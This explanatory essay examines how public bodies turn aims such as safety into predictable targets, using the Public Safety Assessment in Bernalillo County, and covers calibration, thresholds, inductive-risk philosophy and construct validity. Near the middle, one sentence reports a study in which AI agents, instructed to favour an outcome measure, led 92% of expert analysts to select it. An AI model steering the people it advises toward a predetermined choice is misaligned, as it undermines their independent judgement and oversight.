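# Defining and measuring a good outcome in algorithmic public decisions

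## How a public aim becomes a number to predict

Many public bodies use statistical predictions to help decide which defendants to jail before trial, which families to investigate, or who gets a place on an oversubscribed programme. The prediction is usually a score that software, or an official with a points sheet, calculates from a person's records. To build such a system, someone first has to choose an event to predict, and it must be one that past records contain. But courts and agencies exist to do justice, keep people safe or improve health, and no database records those aims directly. Turning an aim into a recorded event takes several steps, including some arithmetic and some decisions that different people might have made differently.

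Pretrial release is a convenient example because most of the steps are documented. In the United States, an arrested person normally sees a judge within 24 to 48 hours. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, demand cash bail, or refuse release (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*). Many judges also see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, has used the PSA for felony cases since 2017. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 cases there in which the defendant was free for some time before the case ended.

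### From the aim to the label

The aim comes from law. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rule 5-401 NMRA* (2025), a judge who releases a defendant must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure that the defendant appears in court and that other people are safe. The law treats jail before trial separately and allows it when the government proves it necessary for public safety, according to New Mexico Courts' *NM Supreme Court revises pretrial rules to promote public safety* (2024). Lawmakers chose these aims, and could have ranked safety above liberty or left safety out.

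Safety is a condition of a whole community, however, and a judge is deciding about one defendant, so the judge needs a property of that defendant that bears on safety. In New Mexico detention hearings, that property is dangerousness. Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Supreme Court Opinion Provides Guidance About Pretrial Detention* reports that the state's top court has told judges to settle first whether the defendant is dangerous. Measurement specialists call such a property a construct, meaning something a measure should capture but nobody can observe directly. Because dangerousness is a construct, a judge can only infer it from evidence and a computer cannot read it from a file.

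A file can contain a later arrest, which becomes the target, the recorded variable that the system predicts. The step from construct to target can be very quick. *PSA Research Summary* (2021), published by APPR, the initiative that supports courts using the tool, lists "community well-being and safety" among the goals of pretrial decisions and then, in a parenthesis, equates it with making rearrest less likely. Arrest is only a stand-in for crime, and builders had alternatives even among court records, such as convictions or felony charges alone.

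APPR's *How the PSA Works* gives the exact definitions. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest while on pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" means the same for a violent offence. "Failure to appear" means the person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. The measurement period lasts as long as the person is free and the case is open, whereas another tool might use a fixed window such as two years. In Bernalillo the median period was about 50 days.

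A label is the target's value for a past case, here yes or no. Assigning labels requires further choices. Severson and Ferguson left out violations of city and county ordinances. They assigned the same "yes" to the 453 cases in which the most serious new charge was a petty misdemeanour and the 22 in which it was a first-degree felony. The court's own actions can also change the labels. In March 2022 the state's Supreme Court made status hearings mandatory for defendants out of custody, and the share of cases with a failure to appear rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 33.5% after it. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings were probably the main reason, since each one was another chance to miss court.

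### What training does

Once the labels exist, the builders have a table with a row for each past case. Each row holds what officials knew when they made the decision, such as age and earlier convictions, followed by the label. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the task as "given x, predict y", where x is what officials knew and y is the label. Training means finding the rule that best predicts the labels across the whole table.

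A simple rule gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up. The training program starts with a set of weights, compares the resulting predictions with the labels, totals the penalties for the misses, and changes the weights to reduce the total. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) describes an early version, the Perceptron, an image-sorting machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It adjusted its weights whenever it put an image in the wrong class. Newer methods fit far more complicated rules and check them on cases held back from training, but they still need a label for every case and a stated penalty for error. The PSA uses a simple rule, and its developers set the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events.

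This procedure finds the rule that best predicts the labels, without any reference to safety. If the labels record arrests, the rule will also reflect whatever makes police more likely to arrest one person than another for the same act. If the builders used convictions instead, the same software could produce a different rule. People choose the target, the facts available to the program and the penalty for an error, and the software computes the weights.

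The accuracy of computed weights also depends on the cases used to compute them. Being 22 or younger adds points to a defendant's PSA arrest score, yet in Bernalillo the correlation between age and new arrests was −0.016, effectively zero. Severson and Ferguson advised the state's courts to reexamine the age factors and then rescore or drop them.

### Scores and calibration

To score a new defendant, an officer looks up nine facts. Seven count towards the arrest score, four count towards the score for missing court, and five determine whether the report carries a "violence flag". Both scores run from 1 to 6. The *PSA Scoring App* does the arithmetic and finds the release conditions that local policy attaches to the result.

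Severson and Ferguson's sample has 1,079 earlier cases in which the defendant scored 4 on both scales, and 273 of them, about 25%, had a new offence on record before the case closed. All a judge can learn about arrest from a defendant's having these scores is that roughly a quarter of past defendants with the same scores had the label "yes". The presentation is also a choice, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) instructs courts to express scores as a likelihood of success, so that 25% becomes 75%.

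A score is calibrated if, among people who receive it, the target occurs as often as the score implies. Because the PSA produces a number from 1 to 6 and not a percentage, its users need a separate estimate of the rate for each score, and an estimate from one place can be wrong in another. In Bernalillo, the rates of new arrest for scores 1 to 6 were 8, 12, 19, 23, 30 and 30%. Slides on the tool's development by Bersch (2016), on the North Carolina courts' website, give 10, 15, 23, 30, 48 and 55%. A Bernalillo judge who relied on the slides would take a 6 to mean a 55% chance of new arrest, when the local rate was 30%. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a court new to the tool will not know its own rates until it has collected data.

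A tool can rank defendants equally well within two groups and still overstate the risk for one group, so similar ranking accuracy does not show that the tool is calibrated. In Bernalillo, a randomly chosen defendant who had a new arrest has a higher overall PSA score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not about 64% of the time. Severson and Ferguson found similar ranking figures across racial groups and wrongly inferred that the tool is "well-calibrated". Testing calibration requires comparing arrest rates among defendants with the same score. Severson and Ferguson also made this comparison, and most differences were not statistically significant, but Native American defendants with an arrest score of 2 had significantly fewer new arrests than white or Hispanic defendants with that score.

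### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To act on a score, a public body needs a threshold above which it intervenes. Suppose a court imposed close supervision based on the arrest score alone. The table applies Severson and Ferguson's counts to 100 released defendants under two possible thresholds.

| Of 100 released defendants | Court acts on scores of 5 and 6 | Court acts on scores of 4, 5 and 6 |
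|---|---|---|
| Court acts; new arrest (true positive) | 6 | 12 |
| Court acts; no new arrest (false positive) | 14 | 32 |
| Court does not act; new arrest (false negative) | 13 | 8 |
| Court does not act; no new arrest (true negative) | 67 | 48 |

A false positive is someone the court restricts who would not have been arrested. A false negative is someone the court does not restrict whom police then arrest. For simplicity, the table assumes that supervision has no effect on arrests. Under the lower threshold, the court restricts about twice as many of the people who are later arrested, but also 18 more people who are not. Both columns use the same scores, with the same calibration. Choosing between them means deciding how many needless restrictions to accept to avoid one missed arrest, and the answer should depend on whether "acting" means a monthly phone call or jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan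 call this a normative policy judgement and note that the algorithm's developers sometimes make it alone.

The labels attached to thresholds can also mislead. In Bernalillo, 8.7% of defendants with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 4.0% of those without it. In *Rationing Justice*, Ciccolini and Conti-Cook cite a nearly identical figure, 8.6%, for defendants the tool labels high-risk, and argue that people who hear such a label imagine a much greater danger.

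PSA courts use a grid with one score along each side, and each box names a level of release. APPR advises a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others to fill in the boxes. It also advises them to leave detention out, because the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant. Our defendant with two 4s falls in the third of Bernalillo's four monitoring levels; one more point on the arrest scale would mean the fourth. Until April 2023 the most severe boxes were labelled "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions", and nearly 18% of the cases in the sample fell into them. Officials then renamed those boxes as the fourth monitoring level, which removed the word "detain" from the sheet judges see but left the scores and the supervision unchanged.

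### The decision, and three things called "the outcome"

The judge makes the decision. When judges in Bernalillo set release conditions, they followed the grid in 79% of cases, were stricter in 12% and more lenient in 9%. In a case before the New Mexico Supreme Court (2022), prosecutors asked for detention, although their supporting papers included a PSA report that recommended release without bail. How much weight judges should give the tool in such hearings is still disputed. In KOB 4's *Court 'clarifies' how judges use tool in pretrial detention hearings*, the district attorney, Sam Bregman, blames the tool for improperly influencing judges, while public defenders support the way judges have used it.

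The next step is to record the result, which is possible only for defendants who were released. Their files eventually show whether they were arrested after release, but nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if freed. Severson and Ferguson had to exclude 9,901 closed cases in which the defendant was never free before the case ended. Released defendants who look similar are an unreliable substitute, because the judge may have seen something that isn't in the file.

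People use the word "outcome" for three different things along this chain:

- **What the system predicts.** For the PSA, this is an arrest or a missed hearing by one defendant.
- **What the decision is meant to bring about.** In New Mexico, this is attendance and safety at the least cost to liberty.
- **What an evaluator later counts as success.** This can be almost anything that someone has data on.

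The last of these varies most. Severson and Ferguson asked how well scores predicted labels, so they count an accurate tool as a success. APPR tells courts to track appearances and the absence of new arrests. Whiting (2026) reports in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* that researchers reviewing Connecticut's bail reform examined the share of defendants in jail and found it unchanged. The New Jersey Judiciary, in its report for 2022 to 2024, groups public safety, new criminal activity, court appearance and the performance of the PSA itself under "outcomes".

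A system can do well on one kind of outcome and fail on another. A county that jailed every defendant would have no arrests on release but would fail the legal aim. A tool could predict arrests very accurately in a county whose judges ignored it, and nothing would improve. So when an agency reports that a system "improves outcomes", the claim means little until readers know which kind of outcome the agency measured.

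### Three kinds of system

Only some government software makes predictions. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation, and *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with college admissions. A college could admit every applicant who has one extracurricular activity and a test score above a fixed cutoff. It could train a model to imitate admissions officers' past decisions. Or it could train a model to predict first-year grades and admit the applicants with the best predictions.

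The PSA is in the same category as the grade predictor. New Mexico now uses it beyond Bernalillo, and the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) covers the same three predictions.

Written rules do not need a target to predict. Officials decide in advance which facts matter, and a clerk or a program checks for them. Wang and colleagues give Indiana's automated welfare eligibility system as an example. But a rule cannot account for facts its writers did not foresee. In one state's system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Rules and predictions can also apply in the same hearing. The New Jersey Judiciary's response on the state's 2027 budget describes courts that use a risk score and decision framework alongside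 statutory amendments from 2022 and 2023. The amendments require Pretrial Services to deny release for specific gun offences and require detention for certain car thefts. For those defendants, the charge determines the outcome regardless of the score. The legislature amended the law again in 2025.

Imitation is the hardest kind to find in current government use. Wang and colleagues give the example of grading essays for TOEFL, an English-language test, with software that learns from human graders' marks. But the textbook chapter points out that when the target is a person's judgment, a system that seems to predict the world is partly imitating that person. The PSA's "failure to appear" is a small example, because a missed hearing counts only if the court responds to it. A defendant whose judge let the absence pass gets the same label as one who came.

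## Where value judgements enter, and whether they can be kept out

Someone had to decide whether the PSA would predict arrests, convictions or something else. That was a value judgement, a judgement about what is good or important rather than what is true, and the developers could not have settled it by studying past cases, however many they had. A builder who wants to stick to facts can leave some of these judgements to others, but not all of them.

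### Why data cannot choose the target

Written out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A training program can rank prediction rules only against a target. The rule that best predicts arrests may be worse than another rule at predicting convictions, so no rule is best until somebody names the event.
2. Past records say what happened: one defendant missed a hearing, and police arrested another.
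3. Statements about what happened do not by themselves entail anything about what officials ought to prevent or bring about.
4. A public body that adopts a target commits itself to a claim about what officials ought to do, namely that they should treat some people differently because this event is likelier for them.
5. So choosing a target requires at least one premise about what is good or important, and the records cannot supply it.

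The argument that value judgements cannot be kept out rests mainly on the gap between "is" and "ought", which David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century: facts about what happens do not by themselves establish what ought to happen. Telling the software to pick whichever event it can predict most accurately does not close this gap, because that instruction is also a claim about what ought to be sought. It is a poor one, since a model could predict almost perfectly whether a defendant's case will eventually close, and no judge would have a use for that prediction. Hardt and Recht note that additional data cannot fix a poor target variable.

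This problem arose in practice when Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 AI models to write prediction software for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Each request included a task description, definitions of the variables and ten example rows. In the child-welfare data, caseworkers had already investigated some of the families and provided services, which may have changed what happened next. Someone screening a new call wants to know what would happen if the agency did nothing, but a programmer could use the same data to predict either that or the recorded outcome.

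When the request gave no hint about which outcome to predict, none of the older models' child-welfare programs tried to predict what would happen without intervention, and only 23% of the newer models' programs did. When the request described the intervention and the purpose of the predictions, nearly all of the newer models' programs did so with the same data.

### The law, agreement and loaded words

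The law can supply the missing premise. In New Mexico, the court rule sets appearance and safety as the aims of release conditions, so the builder need not invent an aim. The choice of aims is still a value judgement, made by lawmakers. The rule also leaves open whether a citation for a petty misdemeanour makes other people unsafe, and whether it should count as much as a first-degree felony. A legislature could write the exact target into a statute and leave builders little to decide, but legislators would then have to answer the same questions.

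People who agree on an aim may still disagree about how to measure it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees. The software needs a specific, measurable target, and managers who all share the aim could still disagree about whether to use sales, supervisors' ratings or length of stay. Even for loan default, which looks more clear-cut, *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders have to choose how many months of missed payments count as a default. A borrower who pays late counts as a failure if the number is one, but may not if it is six. Agreement does make the choice easier if every seriously proposed target would lead to the same decisions, because nobody then has to settle which is best, but those decisions still rest on a value premise, even if everyone accepts it.

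A deeper objection is that facts and values cannot be separated as cleanly as the argument requires. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the word "thick" for concepts such as courage and kindness, which both describe and evaluate, unlike "thin" ones such as good and right. "Neglect" and "dangerous" are thick too. A caseworker who truthfully reports that a parent neglected a child seems to state a fact and also criticise the parent. So perhaps some records do contain values, and inferring an "ought" from an "is" is not always a mistake. Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, notes that some philosophers think thick concepts expose the limits of the distinction between facts and values, while others think they fit many different theories of ethics.

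The argument about targets holds whichever side is right. A caseworker who records neglect has already applied some standard of adequate care, and that standard carries over to a system trained on the label. An arrest record contains no judgement about whether the person is dangerous, so somebody has to add one. Using a thick word such as "neglect" therefore changes who makes the value judgement and when, but the agency still has to decide whether to predict neglect or something else.

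### The cost of being wrong

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the technical work is free of values once the target is fixed. On this view, values affect the choice of target, as they affect the choice of a research topic, but not how the work is then done. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought this reply had some force against earlier arguments, and he looked for a value judgement inside the scientific work itself.

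Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so is judging how much a mistake would matter. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when drawing conclusions from limited evidence.

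Statistical conventions don't remove the value judgement. Using a 5% significance level means tolerating a false alarm in one in twenty tests where there is nothing to find. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

The argument also applies to claims about how predictable life outcomes are. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how people's lives would turn out, where scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude from it that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss out on more effective and consistent policies, whereas the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money and harm the people they wanted to help. How much evidence to demand for either conclusion depends partly on which mistake seems worse.

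Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagined a scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, which a physician wants to give to a child and a vet wants to give to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so if the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of the two may get the wrong advice. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report the probability that the batch is free of live virus, and let the physician and the vet each weigh that probability against what is at stake for them.

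Courts that use risk scores seem to follow Jeffrey's advice, since researchers supply the estimates and officials decide what to do about them.

### From costs to a threshold

Jeffrey's decision rule, the Bayes criterion, is to choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. When there are two possible actions, the rule gives a simple formula for the threshold.

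Let *p* be the probability that the target event will happen if the public body does nothing. Let *a* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *b* the cost of failing to act when the event was going to happen. Acting turns out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is *a*(1 − *p*). The expected cost of not acting is *bp*. Acting is therefore better when

*bp* > *a*(1 − *p*).

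Adding *ap* to both sides gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *a*, so the public body should act when

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Only the ratio between the costs matters. The table shows three ratios. As an illustration, it also shows which PSA arrest scores in Bernalillo County had arrest rates above each threshold.

| Costs | Threshold | Bernalillo scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to act is four times as bad (*b* = 4*a*) | 0.2 | 4, 5 and 6 |
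| Both errors are equally bad (*b* = *a*) | 0.5 | None |
| Acting needlessly is four times as bad (*a* = 4*b*) | 0.8 | None |

The middle row matters because its one-to-one ratio is a common default. Sterner notes in *Everything has its Price* that off-the-shelf classification algorithms give both errors equal weight. A team that never discusses how to weight the errors therefore still uses that ratio. In Bernalillo, a yes-or-no classifier based on the arrest score with that default would predict "no arrest" for everyone.

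The calculation also works backwards. A court that closely supervised only defendants with scores of 5 and 6 would be acting as if missing an arrest were between 2.3 and 3.3 times as bad as a needless restriction, even if the committee members had no such ratio in mind. If it also closely supervised defendants with scores of 4, the ratio would be between 3.3 and 4.3.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and real cases break most of them:

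- **The probability is accurate and describes what would happen without the action.** The Bernalillo rates come from released defendants, some of them already under supervision, so the true rates without supervision could be higher.
- **Acting makes a known difference.** The cost *b* is a net figure, the harm that acting would prevent minus what acting costs. Suppose that a restriction costs 1 unit and an arrest does 5 units of harm. If supervision always prevents the arrest, *b* is 4 and the threshold is 0.2. If supervision works half the time, *b* is 1.5 and the threshold doubles to 0.4.
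- **Both costs fit on one scale.** The two harms must be commensurable, meaning that someone can compare a week in jail with a burglary as amounts of the same thing. Researchers have tried to estimate the harm of jail against the harm of crime, but not everyone accepts that such a comparison makes sense.
- **The costs are the same for everyone.** A curfew might be a nuisance for one defendant and cost a night-shift worker a job. A missed arrest might be for shoplifting or for murder.
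- **Only the expected total matters.** The formula ignores who bears the costs. It also has no place for an absolute right, so anyone who thinks that the state may never jail a person for a predicted crime will reject the calculation however large *a* is.
- **There are two options and no limit on places.** If a programme has room for 50 people, the number of places determines the cutoff.

Jeffrey also considered minimax, a rule that needs no probabilities for the hypotheses and picks the option with the smallest worst-case risk. He thought it far too pessimistic as a general policy, though he allowed that it might suit some situations and said that nobody had worked out which ones. Someone also has to judge which of these rules to use, because the formula does not determine that.

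### Is reporting the probability enough?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and so must still judge how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal. The objection seems stronger for a published tool than for a person thinking privately, because somebody has to choose one number for the tool to print. A person can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a claim about how confident to be.

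Later critics examined how scientists arrive at the number. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca 2021) reviews several of them. Heather Douglas argued that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and interpret data. Daniel Steel added that any probability depends on data and background assumptions that someone has accepted. Eric Winsberg applied the argument to climate models, whose builders often have to choose between solutions to a modelling problem that make different errors more likely. Margaret Morrison replied that estimating uncertainty can involve subjective choices and still be an attempt to find the truth, and Wendy Parker replied that Winsberg exaggerates how much social values affect the estimates. Parker's objection matters here because showing that values could affect a number leaves open how much they do.

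Justin Biddle brought the debate to criminal justice in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2022). He argues that designers of tools that predict reoffending have to make trade-offs that reflect their values, much as human decision-makers do, and that the consequences can fall more heavily on some groups than others. He draws on the idea of epistemic risk, the risk of error at any stage of the work, including before anyone has a hypothesis to accept.

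The Bernalillo study involves a decision of this kind, the choice of significance level. Most of the racial differences in its arrest rates were not statistically significant, and anyone reassured by that is relying on somebody's choice of level. A real difference can easily fall short of significance when a group is small, so a strict level makes it more likely that a tool will overstate the group's risk without anyone noticing, while a looser one produces more false alarms about bias. Jeffrey's supporters could fairly respond that researchers should report each estimated difference with its margin of error, without labelling it significant or not. That would help readers, but each defendant still gets a single score, and whoever maintains the tool still has to decide whether the evidence justifies changing it.

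Karaca's own argument concerns training, where someone has to decide whether all errors get the same penalty. Prindle Institute (2021), in a plain-language summary of Karaca's work, points out that this leaves moral judgements to the person who builds the model. Jeffrey's supporters have a better answer in this case, which is that builders can train a model to estimate probabilities and let officials account for the harm from each kind of error afterwards, when they set the threshold. Karaca's argument is strongest for software that outputs only a yes or a no, since an official who receives a "no" cannot tell whether the probability was 5% or 45%.

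Jeffrey's position still has defenders. Hatchwell defends it in *Individual values and inductive risk*, partly on the grounds that letting values into scientific conclusions conflicts with principles of science ethics. MacGillivray wants risk assessors to measure risks and describe the uncertainty, and to leave values to a separate stage where people decide what to do by explicit criteria.

In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue that the possibility of error, a general feature of knowledge, doesn't show that science needs social values, and that bringing those values in would make disagreements harder to resolve. But their argument mainly concerns the acceptance of scientific theories, which other researchers can test for decades. They allow that, on a narrower reading, the argument from inductive risk may pose a problem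 for scientific advice to policymakers. Risk scores fall within that exception, because a judge has to decide within days and cannot wait for more studies.

### When people disagree about the target

The physician and the vet have different stakes, but they want to know the probability of the same thing. Two judges may want to know the probabilities of different things, since one may care about any new arrest and the other only about violence. A probability of arrest cannot serve both judges, for the same reason that a single verdict on the vaccine could not serve both the physician and the vet. Jeffrey's own argument therefore counts against giving everyone the same target.

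His supporters could respond by reporting a probability for each target, and the PSA partly does this with its three predictions. Separate probabilities matter because the threshold for acting depends on the target. About 30% of Bernalillo defendants with the top arrest score had a new arrest, so the formula favours acting if a missed arrest is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless restriction. Among defendants with the violence flag, 8.7% had a new violent arrest, so a judge who cares only about violence should act on the flag only if missing a violent arrest is more than 10.5 times as bad. Many people would accept that ratio for a serious assault, but that is a different judgement from how bad it is to miss an arrest of any kind.

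A longer list of options doesn't remove the value judgement, because someone has to decide what goes on the list. Speakers at AAP (2026), the conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, made this objection to Jeffrey. They argued that scientists who advise on policy also help to decide which actions, possible states of the world and outcomes are worth considering, so reporting only probabilities doesn't keep facts with the scientists and values with the policymakers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion after conceding that critics were right about Rudner's original argument.

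The division of labour therefore holds only in part. Once everyone has agreed on a target, officials can set the costs themselves and developers can mostly stay out of it. But when the target is in dispute, developers have already influenced the result by choosing which probabilities to report, and officials may not notice. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favour. The instruction was assigned at random, so it could not have reflected a better understanding of the aim.

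### Mixed claims

Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relationship in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. To test it, researchers have to collect data and also decide what it is for a life to go well. If a judge asks whether defendants who score 6 are more dangerous than defendants who score 1, the answer is also a mixed claim, because it depends on a value judgement about what counts as dangerous. Saying only that they are arrested more often would be an ordinary empirical claim.

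This differs from Rudner's problem, which comes from uncertainty. Even if a tool predicted every arrest perfectly, a court would still have to decide whether someone police will arrest for a petty misdemeanour counts as dangerous.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid such judgements. On Alexandrova's reading, he wanted them to restate mixed claims as conditionals. A researcher could say, "If being dangerous means being arrested again, then defendants who score 6 are more dangerous." That is true, but a court can't use it until someone decides whether to accept that definition of dangerous. Alexandrova considers several solutions. Researchers could adopt the community's definition, but its members disagree. Researchers could also report results under every definition, but there are too many, and choosing a shortlist requires judgement.

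Researchers could instead leave definitions to philosophers or elected officials. Alexandrova objects that value questions keep coming up in the details of measurement, long after the main definition is settled, and that researchers learn things that bear on the answers. For example, developmental psychologists think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans. This is a good reason to involve researchers in choosing a definition, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decision.

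Nagel's conditionals are still useful as labels. When a report uses "arrested again" instead of "dangerous", readers can see the judgement they would have to make.

### Why a value-laden choice need not be arbitrary

Even if every target depends on a value judgement, facts can support or undermine the choice of one. Alexandrova quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that evidence can likewise support one scientific theory over another, though it never logically entails a theory. When New Mexico made more hearings mandatory, the share of Bernalillo cases with a failure to appear rose sharply. Anyone who had chosen missed hearings as a sign of a defendant's unreliability then had a reason to reconsider, even if their values hadn't changed.

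Why people made a choice is a separate question from whether they had good reason to make it. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg uses this distinction between motivating and justifying reasons to argue that some claims about algorithms being full of values are too hasty. He still agrees that values inevitably enter. He repeats the example of a politician who votes for better healthcare for the elderly because he owns a nursing home. The politician is motivated by greed, but the policy may be good. Similarly, a team may predict arrests because the arrest data were easy to get. That explains the choice but does not justify it, though there may be a separate justification.

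None of this requires a position on whether there are moral facts, which Alexandrova deliberately leaves open. If there are moral facts, a value premise can be false, and a target can be wrong even when everyone likes it. If there are none, people can still criticise a choice for resting on mistaken beliefs or for conflicting with the chooser's other values. Suppose a committee says that a missed arrest is ten times as bad as a needless restriction, but restricts only defendants with scores of 5 and 6. By the formula, its threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%, and in Bernalillo the risk at every score from 2 upwards exceeds that. The committee has to change the threshold, change the ratio or explain which of the formula's assumptions it rejects.

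Alexandrova worries about two failures. Imposition is when researchers build in values that the people they study have good reason to reject. Inattention is when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She describes a British Treasury economist who insisted that evaluation simply means cost–benefit analysis. She recommends that researchers state the values behind a measure, check whether their conclusion would hold under rival values and, if it wouldn't, consult the people concerned. An agency could take the first two steps for a risk score by publishing the exact definition of what the score predicts and rerunning the analysis with convictions or felony charges instead of arrests.

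Two people with the same facts and consistent values may still disagree about whether a week in jail is worse than a burglary. People who believe in moral facts will say that at least one of the two is mistaken, while people who don't may say that neither is. Both groups can still object to a court that measures outcomes by arrests only because nobody considered another measure.

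## Whether public safety can be measured

A court that wanted to measure public safety by something other than arrests would need a way to compare the alternatives. None of them measures safety directly, so the court has no standard to check the others against. Psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, and in the 1950s they developed methods that researchers now apply to prediction software.

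### Measuring what nobody can observe

Researchers who want to measure a construct have to define it, choose observable signs of it, and test whether the measure behaves as it should. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that even height needs a definition, because someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count and whether standing height suits a person who uses a wheelchair. Once height is defined, researchers can measure it with a ruler and average several readings to reduce the error. No such instrument exists for dangerousness, so they have to infer it from observable signs.

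Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test without a good criterion. A criterion is an outcome that everybody accepts as the thing that matters. When a test has one, researchers can check how well the test predicts it. When no criterion is good enough, they need a theory about how the construct relates to other things, which yields predictions that can turn out false.

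Their invented example is a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. But perhaps the test picks out students with high academic ambitions, who would also sweat. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. No single correlation is conclusive, but together they fit anxiety better than ambition.

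Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Cronbach and Meehl insisted that validity is a matter of degree and thought it a mistake to conclude that a test simply "is valid". They also noted that when two measures disagree unexpectedly, researchers can't tell from the disagreement which measure is wrong, or whether the construct itself is badly formulated.

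A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard people first used to check it. Early thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with people's sense of touch. Thermometers later proved more consistent than touch, and physics explained why, so people stopped using touch to check them. Something similar could happen with measures of offending. However, people could also check thermometers against melting points, which barely vary between samples of the same material, and nobody has found an equivalent reference point for dangerousness.

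### Four tests of a measure

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. Four of them matter most for a risk score.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool from Northpointe, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". That definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that police never solve. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that no system can fully capture crime using arrest data.

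*Convergent validity* is the extent to which a measure agrees with other, well-tested measures of the same construct. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of another tool that relies on arrests, but the agreement would prove little, because both tools miss crimes that don't lead to an arrest. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) repeats a general warning that the comparison measure may share the flaws of the measure under test. A survey of crime victims is a better comparison because it can include crimes that police never heard about.

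*Discriminant validity* is the extent to which a measure does not reflect some other construct. Measures of social intelligence have shown weak discriminant validity because they correlate highly with measures of mental alertness. A risk score has the same weakness if it tracks where police patrol, or how old someone is, more closely than it tracks what the person does.

*Predictive validity* is the extent to which a measure predicts other things that should be related to the construct. Cronbach and Meehl took this to mean correlating a test with a later criterion. Jacobs and Wallach add that what is predicted must lie outside the measure, so predicting more arrests is not evidence of predictive validity for a tool that learned from arrests. On that stricter reading, the PSA's ranking accuracy in Bernalillo shows only that the tool predicts its target. To learn whether it also predicts danger,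 researchers would have to compare its scores with something else, such as hospital records of people whom defendants injured.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

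### When people disagree about the concept

All of these tests require the people using a measure to mean roughly the same thing by the construct. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't, and more data won't resolve their disagreement.

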